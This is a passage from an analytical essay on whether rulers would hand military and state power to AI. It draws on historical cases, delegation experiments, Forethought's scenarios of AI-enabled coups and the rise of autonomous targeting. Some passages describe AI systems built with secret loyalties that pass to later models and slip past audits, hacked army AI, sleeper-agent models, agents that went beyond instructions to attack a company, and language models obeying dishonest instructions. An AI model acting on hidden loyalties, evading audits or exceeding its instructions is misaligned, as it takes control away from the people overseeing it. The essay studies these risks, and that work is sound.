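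By 1982 the war was going very badly for Iraq. Saddam promoted some officers who had fought well, and apparently had as many as 300 senior officers executed for poor performance, but he kept most of the system. In 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, at Iraq's southern tip. That July and the following March his generals persuaded him to expand the Republican Guard, an elite force originally formed to protect the palace, and to run it differently.

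Guard officers now earned promotion by performance in battle, and Saddam dismissed some incompetent friends and relatives. The Guard trained day and night on full-size copies of Iranian defences. Saddam stopped constantly rotating its officers, recalled many political officers from army units, and let field commanders direct battles without waiting for Baghdad. Units and services that he had kept apart could now talk to each other.

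Saddam Hussein kept much of his personal control while improving the Republican Guard. The Guard still reported to him outside the normal chain of command, separate from the regular army and the Popular Army, the party's militia. Most regular units stayed under the old rules, though a few divisions received better training. The Guard's top commanders still came overwhelmingly from the Sunni minority and his home region of Tikrit. He also formed a new Special Republican Guard, mainly from the original Guard's members, to protect him in Baghdad while the improved force was at the front.

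Pelletiere and Johnson (1991), in *Lessons Learned*, a study for the US Army War College, concluded that the generals' strategy would leave Saddam as little more than an observer during campaigns. Talmadge argues that Saddam stayed as involved as before and changed only his aims. Iraqi commanders had much more freedom once a battle began, but Saddam still helped plan the offensives and chose who would lead them.

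In April 1988 Iraq retook Faw in about 35 hours. Some 100,000 Iraqi troops faced at most 15,000 Iranians and used nerve gas, so the victory is weaker evidence that looser control improved the army. Talmadge accepts this, but points out that Iraq had often had more weapons before, and sometimes more men, and had never managed to coordinate its forces. Saddam had also moved the army's best officers into the Republican Guard, so some of the improvement came from better officers rather than looser control.

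Saddam removed much of the Republican Guard's senior leadership as soon as the Iran-Iraq War ended. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) links Saddam's changing view of the threats he faced to the army's return to ineffectiveness, visible in 1991 and again in 2003. An American-led invasion removed him from power in 2003.

Saddam loosened control over one force only after nearly six years of war. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, find that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states. Saddam may therefore have given up some control partly because he had less to fear from his officers, and wanted it back when peace made them dangerous again.

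Iran's leaders never loosened control, even over the Revolutionary Guards, whom they trusted more than the regular army. The fear of losing a war does not always outweigh the fear of a coup, and a study of only those rulers who loosened control would miss cases like Iran's.

### Stalin in 1942

Stalin did more damage to his own officer corps than Saddam did. In the purge that began in 1937, thousands of Soviet officers were dismissed or killed, and three of the army's five marshals died. After Germany invaded in June 1941, he gave political commissars the same authority as commanders, who then needed the commissars' agreement to issue orders. In May 1942 he went ahead with an offensive near Kharkov despite doubts in the General Staff, and when the Germans counterattacked, he refused to call it off until it was too late. More than a quarter of a million of his soldiers were killed, wounded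 or captured.

Over the following months Stalin began to rely much more on professional officers. He appointed Aleksandr Vasilevsky chief of the General Staff in June and made Georgy Zhukov his deputy supreme commander in August. During the autumn he gave them time to prepare the encirclement of the German army at Stalingrad, which began in November. On 9 October he ended the commissars' share in command, so one officer again commanded each unit and a deputy handled political work.

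Stalin remained supreme commander and minister of defence. He approved every major operation, chose the senior commanders and demanded daily reports. He sent Zhukov and Vasilevsky to coordinate several armies at the front as his personal representatives, and he could recall them at any time. Secret police officers stayed with the troops, and in 1943 he put military counterintelligence directly under himself. In July 1942 he forbade withdrawal without orders and set up penal units, with detachments behind the lines to stop men who fled.

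| | Saddam Hussein, 1986–88 | Stalin, 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| What had gone wrong | Six years of war and the loss of Faw | A year of defeats and the disaster at Kharkov |
| What he handed over | Direction of battles, promotion by merit and realistic training, mostly in the Republican Guard | Much operational planning, and sole command of units for officers |
| What he kept | Top appointments, separate forces reporting to him, and a new guard in the capital | Final approval of operations, top appointments and the secret police |
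| What happened afterwards | He removed much of the Guard's leadership in 1988 | He took back coordination of the armies from late 1944 and demoted Zhukov in 1946, but commissars did not regain joint command |

Much of the story of Stalin's growing trust in professional soldiers relies on memoirs that Zhukov and Vasilevsky published after his death, and both men had reason to credit professionals with the victory. His abolition of joint command is easier to document. He had already abolished it once, in 1940, but restored it when Germany invaded.

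Both rulers let others run battles but kept the power to dismiss them. A ruler who made the same arrangement with AI could delegate a great deal and still believe that he was in command. But Saddam could remove his generals in 1988 because other officers were available, even if they were worse. If AI systems ran the war and no people still knew how, a ruler would find it much harder to take the decisions back.

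### Paying for control in the laboratory

Rulers have practical reasons to keep decisions, but people may also like making them. The control premium is economists' term for what someone gives up to make a decision personally. Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening's *The Lure of Authority* (2013) describes an experiment in which a principal could keep the right to choose a project or give it to an agent who preferred a different one. Both players could then pay for a better chance of learning which projects were good. Principals often kept the right even when they would have earned more by giving it away. Players who held the right also spent more on information than was worthwhile, and many who didn't hold it spent too little.

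The result does not show why principals kept the right. They might have liked being in charge, or they might have underestimated the agents. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment that separates the two:

1. The principal says how much effort an agent must promise before she will hand over the decision. More effort means a better chance of success.
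2. At that minimum, she is indifferent between deciding herself and delegating. Each option gives her certain chances of winning certain sums, so it amounts to a lottery.
3. Later she puts a price on both lotteries, without any mention of who decides. If she cares only about money, the prices should be the same.
4. If she prices the delegation lottery higher, the difference is what she was willing to give up to decide for herself.

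Suppose she values the lottery from deciding herself at 100 points and the lottery from delegating at 115. She had already said that the two options were equally good, so when she kept the decision, she in effect gave up 15 points for it.

A large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it could earn them, and on average they gave up a little over 16% for it. They valued it more when the stakes were higher. Surprisingly, they also valued it more when the agent's interests were closer to their own, although such an agent should be easier to delegate to. So even a perfectly aligned AI adviser might not remove a ruler's wish to decide.

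In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler had participants choose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their own beliefs about who would do better, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they wanted only to maximize their expected earnings. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

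Most states are led by more than one person, and groups value control differently from individuals. Teams that reach decisions smoothly value it much less than individuals do, and often not at all, while teams that quarrel value it very highly. If politicians behave as these teams did, a divided leadership might resist delegating to AI more strongly than a united one.

### Handing the decision to a machine

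Those experiments all asked people to delegate a decision to another person. *Rise of the Machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) compared this with delegating to an AI. Participants were more willing to delegate to the AI, especially when the decision could lose them money, perhaps because few people suspect a program of letting them down for selfish reasons, as another person might. Rulers have far more at stake, so they might be even more willing to delegate to an AI.

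Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that many people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. In their later experiments, many more participants chose to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and almost as many did so when they could make only very small adjustments. The participants seem to have wanted some control, but not necessarily much. A ruler might also be satisfied with the right to make small changes, and he could then lose most of his real authority without feeling that he had.

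The kind of decision matters as well. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) found that people dislike machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the results are good. People objected less when the machine only gave advice. Rulers might therefore be slower to delegate killing than tax assessment. They might also be tempted to call a system an adviser when it is in effect making the decision.

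Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested a different motive for delegating. Participants earned more for reporting higher dice rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could give a machine a general goal and leave the details to it. Language models were also much more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. People sometimes want to delegate a decision because they would be ashamed to make it themselves, and an official who must order something unpleasant may feel the same.

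Language models are now far more capable than the ones in those experiments. If the share people will give up for control stays roughly constant while the machines improve, they will lose more each year by deciding for themselves. A person who would give up 16% of a result's value to decide for himself should hand the decision over once the machine's result is worth about a fifth more to him than his own, unless he has some other reason not to.

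### What students can show about rulers

Rulers also have another reason to keep command, which the experiments leave out by design. Bartling and colleagues measured how much people value a decision right for its own sake, after removing any practical benefit. Saddam kept command mainly because he thought he could be killed if he lost it. Experiments with students' winnings can't measure that fear, and the vizier model suggests that the fear could justify giving up almost any amount of competence if plots were common enough.

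Students and rulers also differ in who bears the losses when they refuse to delegate. A student loses her own money, but when Saddam refused, soldiers died and other Iraqis bore most of the losses, at least until the war threatened his rule. For this reason alone, we should expect rulers to accept larger losses than students do to keep control, whatever their personalities.

Personality could push the other way. People who fight their way to the top of a state probably enjoy power more than the average student, but they also have to delegate constantly to get there and are used to relying on other people's work. No one has run these experiments on heads of state, so it is hard to say which matters more. The premium rises with the stakes, which suggests that it doesn't disappear when decisions become important, but even the largest sums in a laboratory are tiny compared with what is at stake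 in a president's decisions.

Experiments are also too short for participants to grow dependent on the agent. A participant decides whether to delegate only a few times within an hour or two. Stalin worked with Zhukov and Vasilevsky for years and still believed he could run a war without them. But a president who has let AI draft his budgets for ten years may value control as much as before, yet have no staff who could write a budget without it.

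## Does replacing soldiers, police and officials with AI make a ruler safer?

Rulers who fear coups tend to choose dependent subordinates over able ones. An AI that obeyed only the ruler would be both dependent and able, so a ruler who distrusts his officers might use it to replace them. He might instead keep AI away from weapons and policy for fear that it would betray him too, and the popular claim that rulers would never let AI take command assumes that he would.

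### Why a frightened ruler might prefer machines

Much of what rulers fear in their agents comes from the agents' own interests, as with Egorov and Sonin's clever vizier and Paine's professional officers. If a ruler could be sure that the software replacing them had nothing to gain from a change of ruler, he would no longer have to give up competence to get loyalty.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also lists firmer control among the motives for automating the state. On this view, a ruler's fear of his staff adds to the pressure of competition, whereas the popular reply works only if the two oppose each other. We should not expect only rich democracies to be interested. In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, the political scientist Michael Horowitz warned that looking only at countries like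 the United States could miss important trends.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest account of how AI could replace disloyal agents. They argue that someone with advanced enough AI could stage a coup without human supporters. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which was far beyond anything available when they wrote. Davidson, however, doubts that rulers would lose power to AI.

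### Obedience, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three risk factors that would make a coup easier, even in a stable democracy.

An AI workforce could be built to obey a single leader. Forethought does not expect this by default, because lawmakers and the public will press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state has real legal authority, so a demand that military robots obey the commander-in-chief sounds proper. Someone must also decide what the robots do when his orders conflict with the law. In one of the scenarios Forethought invented, a country under threat rushes to replace soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders.

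Another risk is secret loyalty, in which an AI system is secretly disposed to serve someone other than its apparent owner. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is the head of a leading AI company. He could replace his staff with AI systems that obey him and order them to build the hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass it to the next, and one would eventually design weapons for the army.

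The remaining factor is exclusive access to AI that helps with seizing power. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies can afford to build the best systems, and those that can will probably not release the most dangerous abilities to the public. Once AI can do AI research, even a company's own researchers may lose access. A few executives or officials could then have far better strategic advice and hacking tools than anyone who might oppose them.

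A head of state could use all three. He could make military systems answer to him personally and replace officials who delay, leak or refuse, including those in bodies that are supposed to check him, such as electoral commissions. Governments usually lack the staff to use all their legal powers, so cheap AI labour would let him enforce neglected laws against his opponents. He could ask his own AI advisers which steps he would get away with, and whether the military's systems were loyal enough to support a coup. In another scenario, a president whose legislature opposes him uses superior hacking tools to disable some of his own army's robots and imposes martial law with the rest.

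Forethought presents these stories as illustrations. Most of them require legislators, judges and generals to allow the AI systems into service without good rules, and those people would have reasons to object. Still, a sitting ruler would have less to do than an outsider, because many of the steps look like ordinary administration until late in the process.

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why the loyalty of a minority of forces can decide whether a coup succeeds. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so in a crisis they try to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won, or gather the generals and tell them that everyone has agreed, and the claim becomes true if nobody objects.

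An AI guard that obeyed only the ruler would not change sides because of a broadcast. That would help him, but less so if its designers had told it to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Davidson suggests that a plot might then succeed with only 10% of the forces secretly loyal to the plotter, because the other 90% would not stop them.

### When soldiers will not shoot

Rulers also need people who will act against a crowd. On 26 February 1917, by the calendar Russia then used, soldiers of the Volynsky guards regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd. They mutinied the next morning, other regiments joined them, and Nicholas II abdicated within days.

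A robot would not be distressed by such an order. Forethought calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. It wants designers to build a similar reluctance into military AI, so that a system sometimes refuses an order even when a leader insists it is legal. It concedes that people may not trust a weapon with that judgement. In 2025, military AI simply followed instructions, and its human operators were responsible for obeying the law.

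Most rulers would rather not have to shoot protesters. If the police can identify the organisers of a protest early, a few officers can arrest them at home, and the ruler never has to find out whether the army would fire. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, note that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching a population. They compared six systems for surveillance, policing and targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that help authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies alike, though in different combinations, whereas they had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. For example, governments pooled administrative records for police use, and the people operating the systems often did not follow the rules meant to keep humans in charge. The comparison relies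 on public material about systems that are partly secret, so it may have missed features that governments hide well.

### Protest and facial recognition in China

The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether protests in China lead local police to buy facial-recognition software and whether the software then reduces protest.

They combined records of 9,267 local protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The events came from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world, and the contracts came from the Chinese finance ministry's database. By matching the contracts to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies, they found 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies.

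They then compared each prefecture, the level of government below the province, with itself from quarter to quarter, removing changes that affected the whole country and allowing for differences in local income, population and government revenue. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies, its security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, and the increase faded in later quarters, which suggests that the agencies were reacting to the unrest.

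Something else might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore predicted unrest from the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but should not otherwise affect what software the police buy. They statistically selected the most useful predictors from 18 weather measures and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The unrest predicted this way was followed by an even larger rise in purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

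The effect on protest was harder to measure, because places with more unrest buy more of the software. The researchers looked at weather that usually brings unrest, and found that it brought less where security agencies already had more facial recognition. Software that banks, hospitals and schools had bought made no such difference, so the reduction probably came from policing rather than from something else about places that buy a lot of technology.

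Agencies that bought more of the software later hired fewer police, and a larger share of their new hires had skilled desk jobs. After unrest, agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. So AI seems to have replaced some police work in an autocracy and made unrest less likely, though Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

The study is weaker evidence about the ruler's own safety. Its main analysis covers purchases by prefectures but not by the central and provincial governments, so the buyers were local officials who may have worried as much about their superiors as about protesters. Facial recognition also guards against protesters, whereas insiders have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. A ruler may face a new danger from insiders, because a small office staff with access to every camera knows more than a large force of patrolmen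 did.

### Who else the system might obey

An ordinary plotter has to recruit people, any of whom may inform on him. Someone who built a secret loyalty into a ruler's AI guard would need few accomplices, or none, so there would be less risk of informers or rumours. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their purpose until they can act on it. In 2025 such deception was still crude and easy to discover, and Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to hide in a prominent AI system. It expects hiding such deception to become easier as AI does more of the research. Detection may improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or no access to its training data. Even a careful inspection when an army buys a system may come too late, because an earlier system at the company may already have passed on the loyalty.

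A rival could also steal control of the AI systems. To take over a human guard, he has to win over its officers a few at a time. But many AI systems may share the same flaw, particularly if one company's AI designed most of them, and he could then seize or disable them all at once. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the advice system the whole army relies on and use it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. Singh's plotters use a radio station for the same purpose, but here each soldier would get the message from a system he trusts.

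An AI system may also obey no one. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions during a test and attacked another company.

### When the supplier sets limits

A ruler who buys AI depends on the seller in ways he would not depend on a rifle dealer, because the seller can shape what the system will and won't do and usually has to keep updating it. In 2026 the American defence department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute over how much control a seller should have over what its AI does.

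The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the account in Anthropic's petition to the court. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy for government customers, and that September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Defence contractors could no longer use its products in their work for the department, which also began removing Claude from its own systems.

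In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of the designations. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's intentions, but held that those intentions did not matter under the law behind this designation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not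 cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to take the case.

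The two restrictions Anthropic kept cover much of what a frightened ruler would want from AI, which is to watch his own population and fight without soldiers. Soldiers who refuse an order decide individually, usually at the last moment, whereas a company can build the refusal into every copy of its model before anyone gives the order. So a ruler who replaced his troops to avoid refusals might find that the company now had the power to refuse.

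A government can drop a supplier whose contract terms it dislikes. Forethought had hoped that such terms would restrain governments because a government cannot change them alone. Instead of changing Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon dropped the company and punished it in a way that other suppliers will have noticed. Dropping a supplier works if others can do the job nearly as well. A small country that buys its AI from a single foreign company would have much less bargaining power.

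A large state could build its own AI, but then it would depend on its technicians. The chief engineer would be as well placed to betray the ruler as the head of the secret police. Forethought imagines an American government project whose director makes every future system secretly loyal to himself, then has the army's robots surround the White House.

### Loyalty without rewards or punishments

Rulers keep human subordinates obedient largely with money, jobs and fear, none of which would obviously work on software. A ruler can execute one general to frighten the others, for example, but deleting one AI model does not frighten the rest. A loyal AI guard saves him the money he would have spent on keeping a human guard loyal, but he can't use rewards or threats to control a disloyal one.

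In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), a work of legal theory, Veitch makes a broader version of the argument. He argues that the usual legal means cannot hold autonomous AI to account because sanctions do not motivate it. He thinks authoritarian states are as exposed to this problem as democracies, and points to governments' growing reliance on companies such as Palantir, whose chief technology officer said in 2021 that the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system".

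Veitch goes too far in treating AI as beyond the reach of the state. A government can punish the people who build and run a system, retrain the system or switch it off. But a ruler must first notice that something has gone wrong, and he needs technicians he trusts to carry out his response. Noticing may be the hardest part. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour in the economy to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to supervise closely, and an army of AI systems could be just as hard to watch.

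### How trustworthy an AI guard would have to be

Suppose the ruler in the invented example of the weak and strong guards can also choose an AI guard. It fights as well as the strong human guard and never plots on its own account, but it has a chance q of being subverted, meaning that it obeys someone else at the decisive moment or simply disobeys. The ruler survives if the guard is neither beaten by an outside enemy nor subverted. Under a high threat, his chance of survival is 0.90 × (1 − q). The best human option gave him 72%, so the AI guard is better if q is below 20%. Under a low threat, his chance is 0.97 × (1 − q). The weak human guard gave him 85.5%, so the AI guard is better if q is below about 12%.

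The table adds two cases from the earlier discussion, both under a high threat. In the first, the threat makes the human army loyal and cuts its coup risk to 5%, as McMahon and Slantchev would expect. In the second, the strong guard might stand aside, as in Paine's model, and the ruler does better with the weak guard.

| Situation | Best human guard | Chance of survival with it | AI guard is better if q is below |
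|---|---|---|---|
| High threat | Strong | 72.0% | 20% |
| Low threat | Weak | 85.5% | about 12% |
| High threat that keeps the army loyal | Strong | 85.5% | 5% |
| High threat, and a strong guard that might stand aside | Weak | 66.5% | about 26% |

A ruler with a loyal army should replace it only with a very trustworthy machine. One who expects his soldiers to abandon him can accept an untrustworthy machine, so the most insecure rulers may be the first to switch. Making the machine better at fighting would not change this much. Even a machine guard that no outside enemy could defeat would be worse than the strong human guard under a high threat if q were above 28%.

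The ruler could also divide the guard among three suppliers, an old coup-proofing method. Suppose a plotter has a 15% chance of subverting each supplier's systems, and success with one does not help with the others. If the plotter needs two of the three, his chance is about 6%, which is low enough to make the AI guard the better choice even under a low threat. But if he needs only one because the other two would stand by, as in Davidson's example of the loyal 10%, his chance rises to about 39%, and the ruler should keep his soldiers. If all three systems share a flaw, dividing the guard may achieve nothing.

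All of this assumes that the ruler knows q, but he probably can't. Political scientists have counted coups by human guards for decades and still disagree about the total, and there is no record for AI guards because no ruler has yet relied on one. Testing would not settle it either, since a system secretly loyal to someone else would be built to pass. The risk also depends on how good his rivals' hacking tools are, which they have good reason to hide, and it may change whenever the supplier updates the software. His best sources of advice are the supplier, his own engineers and perhaps another AI system, and he has reason to suspect each of them.

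Human guards are dangerous too, but they give some warning. Officers complain, informers report them, and a failed plot shows the ruler that he has a problem. These signs let him partly estimate the danger from his officers. If he replaces them with machines, he may be unable to estimate the danger he faces.

A ruler might therefore use AI to monitor cameras and manage files, where a failure would harm him least, and keep human guards around the palace. The purchases in China fit that pattern, although they would look much the same if the police had just bought what was for sale.

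## How strong is the pressure to hand targeting to AI?

A ruler can take his time deciding whether to trust AI with the palace guard. In a war he may have much less time, because an enemy that finds and hits targets faster will destroy his forces while he hesitates. Armies face several pressures to let machines choose targets. People react too slowly to stop some weapons, jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, armies run short of soldiers, and sensors find more targets than staff can check. An army can relieve some of these pressures and still have people choose the targets. For example, it can add staff to check more targets, but that won't help against weapons that move too fast for people to stop.

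### When people are too slow

Navies let machines decide when to fire decades before modern AI. In 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself. A missile flying just below the speed of sound crosses the gun's range of about a mile in roughly five seconds. A sailor can't reliably read a screen, decide and press a button in that time.

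A ship's crew still decides when to switch its Phalanx gun to automatic. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew had left the Phalanx on standby, so it never fired, and 37 sailors died. Automation has also led to deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries, which could run almost entirely automatically, mistook a British and an American aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Armed forces kept both weapons and still decide when each may fire by itself.

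Speed was also the argument for automating a much larger defence. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative set out to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. The political scientist Jon Lindsay recounts in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could write software for it that would work the first time. Programmers would have to guess what enemy missiles and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Programmers had repaired other military software in the field, on ships and in Vietnam, but Parnas expected this war to last only 30 to 90 minutes, too short for repairs. The project never got beyond research, so nobody found out whether he was right.

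The need for speed is a reason to automate, but it does not guarantee that automation will work. Phalanx's task was much easier than that of Reagan's system, because almost anything flying fast and low towards a warship in wartime is a threat.

Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone, does a similarly narrow job. It can detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the machine fire under rules people set beforehand. It gives no casualty figures, but the reasoning is plausible, partly because mistakes do less harm when the target has no crew. The pressure of speed is strongest in this kind of defence and weaker in attack, where the side that strikes first can usually choose when to act.

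### Jammed radios

A pilot flies a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. The defender's jammers work best close to the target, so the pilot often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres, when it is most needed. Engineers have responded with software that lets the pilot pick out a vehicle while the link still works, then steers the drone into that vehicle if the link fails. The software only completes an attack on a target the pilot has already chosen.

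When The Cipher Brief published its article, most autonomy in Ukraine was still of this kind or helped drones navigate and avoid collisions. Both armies also avoid jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a long, thin fibre-optic cable to carry the signal. The cable adds weight and limits the drone's range, so it does not suit every attack.

Two reports from the summer of 2026 describe machines that went further. According to a report published on 10 June, Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled drones to identify and attack targets with no human in the loop. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes the details to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said that the drones had lost communications and relied on AI on board, and they reportedly killed Russian soldiers. The claim rests on his word, and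 a developer has an interest in advertising what drones can do. The attack may have happened before 10 June.

The other report concerns a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July. Investigators found an Nvidia chip and cameras on board but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders, who are not neutral, concluded that it had guided itself throughout. If the drone really had no antenna, that is good evidence that no operator was steering it. It is weaker evidence that the drone chose whom to attack, since cruise missiles have flown to fixed points without an operator for decades and a camera can help a drone find either a place or a person.

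The two cases suggest that letting machines choose targets has become technically easy enough for someone to try, but neither shows that jamming has forced an army to do it routinely.

An enemy who jams signals can also deceive the AI that replaces the operator. Homeland Security Newswire warns that camouflage and false signals could distort what an AI system observes. It says the danger would grow with systems that keep learning in combat, since their behaviour might drift from what testers approved. Parnas similarly worried that an enemy might change its missiles on the day of an attack. Neither of the drones reported in 2026 kept learning in combat.

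### Too few soldiers

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers also puts constant pressure on it to hand targeting to AI. When he became defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that two million men of military age were evading mobilisation. According to The Cipher Brief, front-line units had 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have had, and some had only 30%.

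Drone operators are among the soldiers Russia most wants to kill. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in one week to attacks by forces that included Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit. Evacuating the wounded takes one to three days. The 70% figure is self-reported, and "up to" means the actual share could be much lower, but the work is clearly dangerous.

Fedorov has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". His nearer goal is to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, and his ultimate goal is full autonomy. An operator who moves to an office in Lviv is safer and still chooses the target. Ukraine has also used armed ground robots this way. In late 2025 they held front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe places. The robots were reloaded every 48 hours.

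Remote control protects operators, but it doesn't reduce the number an army needs, because each drone still takes one operator's full attention. Autonomy could reduce that number. If software let each operator supervise three drones instead of one, a unit that had lost half its operators could fly one and a half times as many drones as it did at full strength. A commander with too few people would find that very hard to refuse. Jamming has technical remedies that leave an operator in charge of every drone, but a shortage of operators does not.

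Drones already account for much of the killing in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials said that by the end of 2025 drones accounted for more than 80% of the enemy targets their forces destroyed. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report from September 2026, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because destroying a target, such as an empty truck, doesn't always cause a casualty. Both come from the war's participants or unnamed estimators. Neither measures how often AI chose the target, and a human pilot flew most of these drones. The figures show that Ukraine could not easily fight without drones, but they are far from showing that it needs autonomous ones.

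### More targets than anyone can look at

Ukraine's Avengers software searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one about every 50 seconds. People then validate the targets and decide which are worth using scarce ammunition on. Ukrainian officials say Avengers filters information for people to judge and does not replace their judgement.

The volume alone is mainly a reason to hire more analysts. If an analyst spent five minutes on each item, a week's output would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40 hours each. At an hour per item, it would take 300 people. Ukraine could find 25 analysts and perhaps 300, and they could work far from the front.

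Haste makes the pressure to hand targeting to AI much harder to resist. A truck parked under trees may leave in ten minutes, so an army can't put it in a queue. One-way attack drones cost as little as $400, and in 2025 Ukraine allocated $2.8 billion to buy millions of them, so a weapon is usually ready to hit whatever the software finds. According to The Cipher Brief, cheap drones and AI have together cut the time between spotting a target and striking it from days to minutes. At that pace, officers may approve what the software shows them without really checking it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

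### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used AI in its campaign against Iran in early 2026. The campaign's most widely repeated statistic came from US Central Command, which ran the operation and claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Homeland Security Newswire reports that AI-assisted systems helped achieve this pace.

The number of strikes is Central Command's own claim. It is also weak evidence of how quickly anyone chose the targets, because the opening attack in a war can draw on lists that planners have spent months preparing. AI may have helped to build the lists, update them, or assign aircraft and missiles to targets, and each task would involve a different amount of delegation.

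According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Anthropic's tools on the Pentagon's classified networks were among those available for operations in Iran. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets", but this too is one party's account, and "select" might not cover software that recommends a target to an officer who accepts it. The Pentagon has opened an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, that killed an estimated 120 children. The strike does not prove that a machine chose badly, since people have bombed schools because of faulty information in many wars. Some targeting experts hope that more AI would prevent such errors, for example by automatically checking targets against public maps.

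The evidence from Iran therefore supports the fairly modest claim that the American military wanted to strike faster than its staff could have managed alone and used AI to help. People outside the government still don't know whether AI chose any of the targets, in the sense that a different system would have led to different strikes.

### What American policy allows

American policy on autonomous weapons is looser than many in the armed forces have believed. In 2021 an army colonel who worked on counter-drone weapons said Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone could meet that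 standard by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

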